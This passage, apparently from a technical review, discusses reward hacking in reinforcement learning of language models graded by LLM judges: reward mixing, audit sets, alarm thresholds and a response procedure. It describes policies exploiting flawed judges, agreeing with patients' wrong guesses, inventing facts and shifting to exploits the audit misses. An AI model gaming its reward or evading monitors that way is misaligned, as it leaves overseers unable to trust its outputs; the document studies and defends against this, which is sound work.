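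Easier problems reduced reward hacking with or without a monitor. Without one, all the runs on hard problems ended in reward hacking, but only 60% of the runs on easy problems did, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy-problem runs barely changed the result. This agrees with Lyu, Zhao and Qin's finding that exploits spread only on hard questions, and it means a team can also adjust task difficulty as part of the reward mix.

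The researchers then combined easier problems, a lower flagging threshold and a stronger judge in two other tasks. In one, the policy answered patients' questions and earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, as it might with a biased judge. The changes reduced this agreement to about the level of a run without the flawed reward. In the other, the policy wrote biographies. The improved judge stopped it from inventing facts, but an improved probe helped little. All the experiments used the same small policy, and the researchers knew the loophole in every task. A team that sees disagreement rising during training may not know what the loophole is.

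### Setting the weights automatically

A team could write a rule that adjusts the reward mix during training instead of doing it by hand. Su found the exploited judge in a sweep for AbReward, a project on this subject. According to *When the Judge Gets Played*, AbReward aims to teach a policy to abstain without making it worse at math or question answering. The companion paper does not appear to be public, so its rule for combining the rewards is unknown.

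No published method appears to set the weights of a reward mix from a judge's measured error rates. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues) combines scores for many safety rules using the entropy of each rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly they are spread across the scale. Rules with high entropy tended to be worse at identifying the responses that people preferred. Entropy is easy to compute without labels, but it can't detect exploitation. If a policy learns to earn the top rating every time, the entropy falls to 0, which would count in the judge's favor under a weighting that favors low entropy.

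*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the policy's attempts succeed. The reward is 1 when every attempt in the group fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This works if the verdicts are right, but it would make a strict judge's mistakes worse. If the judge rejects "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic in every response, the measured success rate is 0, and "I don't know" earns the highest possible reward. Abstaining already earned more than a rejected answer under the fixed rewards in Yue and Vance's experiments, and the difference would be twice as large with *TIAR*.

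A rule based on measured errors could weight each kind of question by the judge's J on it. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on history questions, its J is 0.60, and if it accepts 95% and 85% on law questions, its J is 0.10. History questions would then count six times as much. The weights would have to multiply the advantages, because GRPO cancels a change in the scale of the rewards. If the policy began to exploit the judge on history questions, J would fall and training on those questions would slow down. Nobody seems to have tested this rule, and it requires known answers for every kind of question it covers.

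### What happens to the check when it affects the reward

Any such rule makes the disagreement less useful as a warning, because the check then influences which exploits survive. Suppose that 100 of 200 training runs exploit their judge, and that the audit set detects 80 of those. The log is flat in the other 120 runs, 20 of which (17%) exploit the judge. Now suppose the team penalizes whatever the audit detects. In half of the 80 detected runs the exploitation stops, and in the other half the policy switches to a form that the audit misses. The number of runs that exploit the judge falls from 100 to 60, but the log is now flat in all 200, so 30% of the runs with a flat log exploit the judge. The numbers are invented, but Wong and colleagues saw both effects in their monitored runs.

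A check can lose its independence even if no response is penalized for failing it, as in Wahi's tuning of a judge's prompt. Suppose a team tries ten judge prompts that all have a true FPR of 0.30, measures each on 200 wrong answers, and keeps the one with the lowest measured FPR. The standard error is 0.032, and the lowest of ten such measurements is on average about one and a half standard errors too low, so the chosen prompt will appear to have an FPR of about 0.25. Retraining the judge on audit questions, for example by applying *VERA*'s method to them, creates the same problem.

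Some checks are not independent of the training reward. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the main test is the reward on held-out questions, scored by the same judge used in training. This held-out reward rises with the training reward, but as Su's sweep showed, such a test can rule out only memorization. *Rubric-Grounded RL* acknowledges that its judge had not yet been compared with people or with other judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor's log is a better example to follow, because the answer key scored every response but had no weight in the reward.

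### A procedure

The table shows one way to act on a rising disagreement while keeping part of the evidence untouched. The last column marks which steps researchers have tried and which are inferences.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Divide the known-answer questions into a working set, used to tune the judge and the weights, and a reserved set that nobody uses for tuning. Include hard questions in both. | The split is an inference from cases like Wahi's. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested the role of hard questions. |
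| Before training | Choose one category of known-answer questions on which the judge alone sets the reward, without seeing the reference answers. Keep it out of the other sets. | Inference |
| Before training | Write down the cut-off for acceptance, the alarm threshold and the possible responses to an alarm. | Wang tested the alarm rule. Deciding on the responses in advance is an inference. |
| After an alarm | Have a person read 50 disputed answers. Have the judge rescore saved responses from step 0. Recompute the FPR on questions that the policy got wrong at both checkpoints. | Researchers have used versions of all three checks, though not as a set. |
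| After an alarm | Look for features that the accepted wrong answers share, and test whether adding or removing one changes the judge's verdict. | Su tested adding a feature. Removing one is an inference. |
| Changing the reward | Return to a checkpoint from before onset and train two copies, one with the old reward and one with the new. | Inference |
| After the change | Compare the two copies on the reserved set, and have people read responses to judge-only tasks from both. | Inference |

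The alarm can sound when the fooled fraction passes 0.3 in two consecutive windows, as in Wang's study. An alarm should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic change to the reward, because in most of Wang's runs the policy's training accuracy was still rising when the alarm sounded.

The findings after an alarm should determine the change. If the disputed answers turn out to be right, the checker needs repair and the reward can stay as it is. If the accepted wrong answers share a feature, the team can penalize that feature or rewrite the criterion or prompt that rewards it, as with Su's shorter grading prompt. If they are ordinary mistakes with nothing in common, the team needs a better judge. It can have the judge solve the problem first when answers are short, or add an opponent when they are longer, as in the debate experiments. If most of the exploitation occurs on questions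 where every response is wrong, a higher w won't help, but gating the rubric score or using easier questions might. If the judge is rejecting right answers, a stricter cut-off would make the problem worse.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps because a repaired judge may still reinforce an exploit that has already spread. Exposure measures this reinforcement as the number of rewards the exploit earns per step. Suppose an exploit appears in 2% of 256 responses per step and the judge accepts 60% of those, for an exposure of about 3. Later, the exploit appears in half of the responses, and the team switches to a judge that accepts only 10% of those. Exposure is then about 13, four times as high as at the start, even though the new judge accepts the exploit one-sixth as often. Using the new judge from the earlier checkpoint would give an exposure of about 0.5. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested exposure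 only at the start of training, so applying it later is an extrapolation.

The team needs the copy that keeps the old reward because the disagreement might have stopped rising anyway, as it did in some of Wang's runs under the strongest judge. Without that copy, the team could credit the new reward with an improvement it did not cause. If computing time allows, the team should train each copy with more than one random seed, because Zhou's runs with identical settings ended very differently.

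The team should use the reserved set only to choose between the two copies. If the result leads to another change, the set has influenced the reward, and the next comparison needs new questions. A team that expects several rounds of changes should divide its reserved questions into batches at the start and use one batch per decision. Each batch needs a few hundred wrong answers to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the FPR, so the number of questions with known answers may limit how many decisions the team can make this way.
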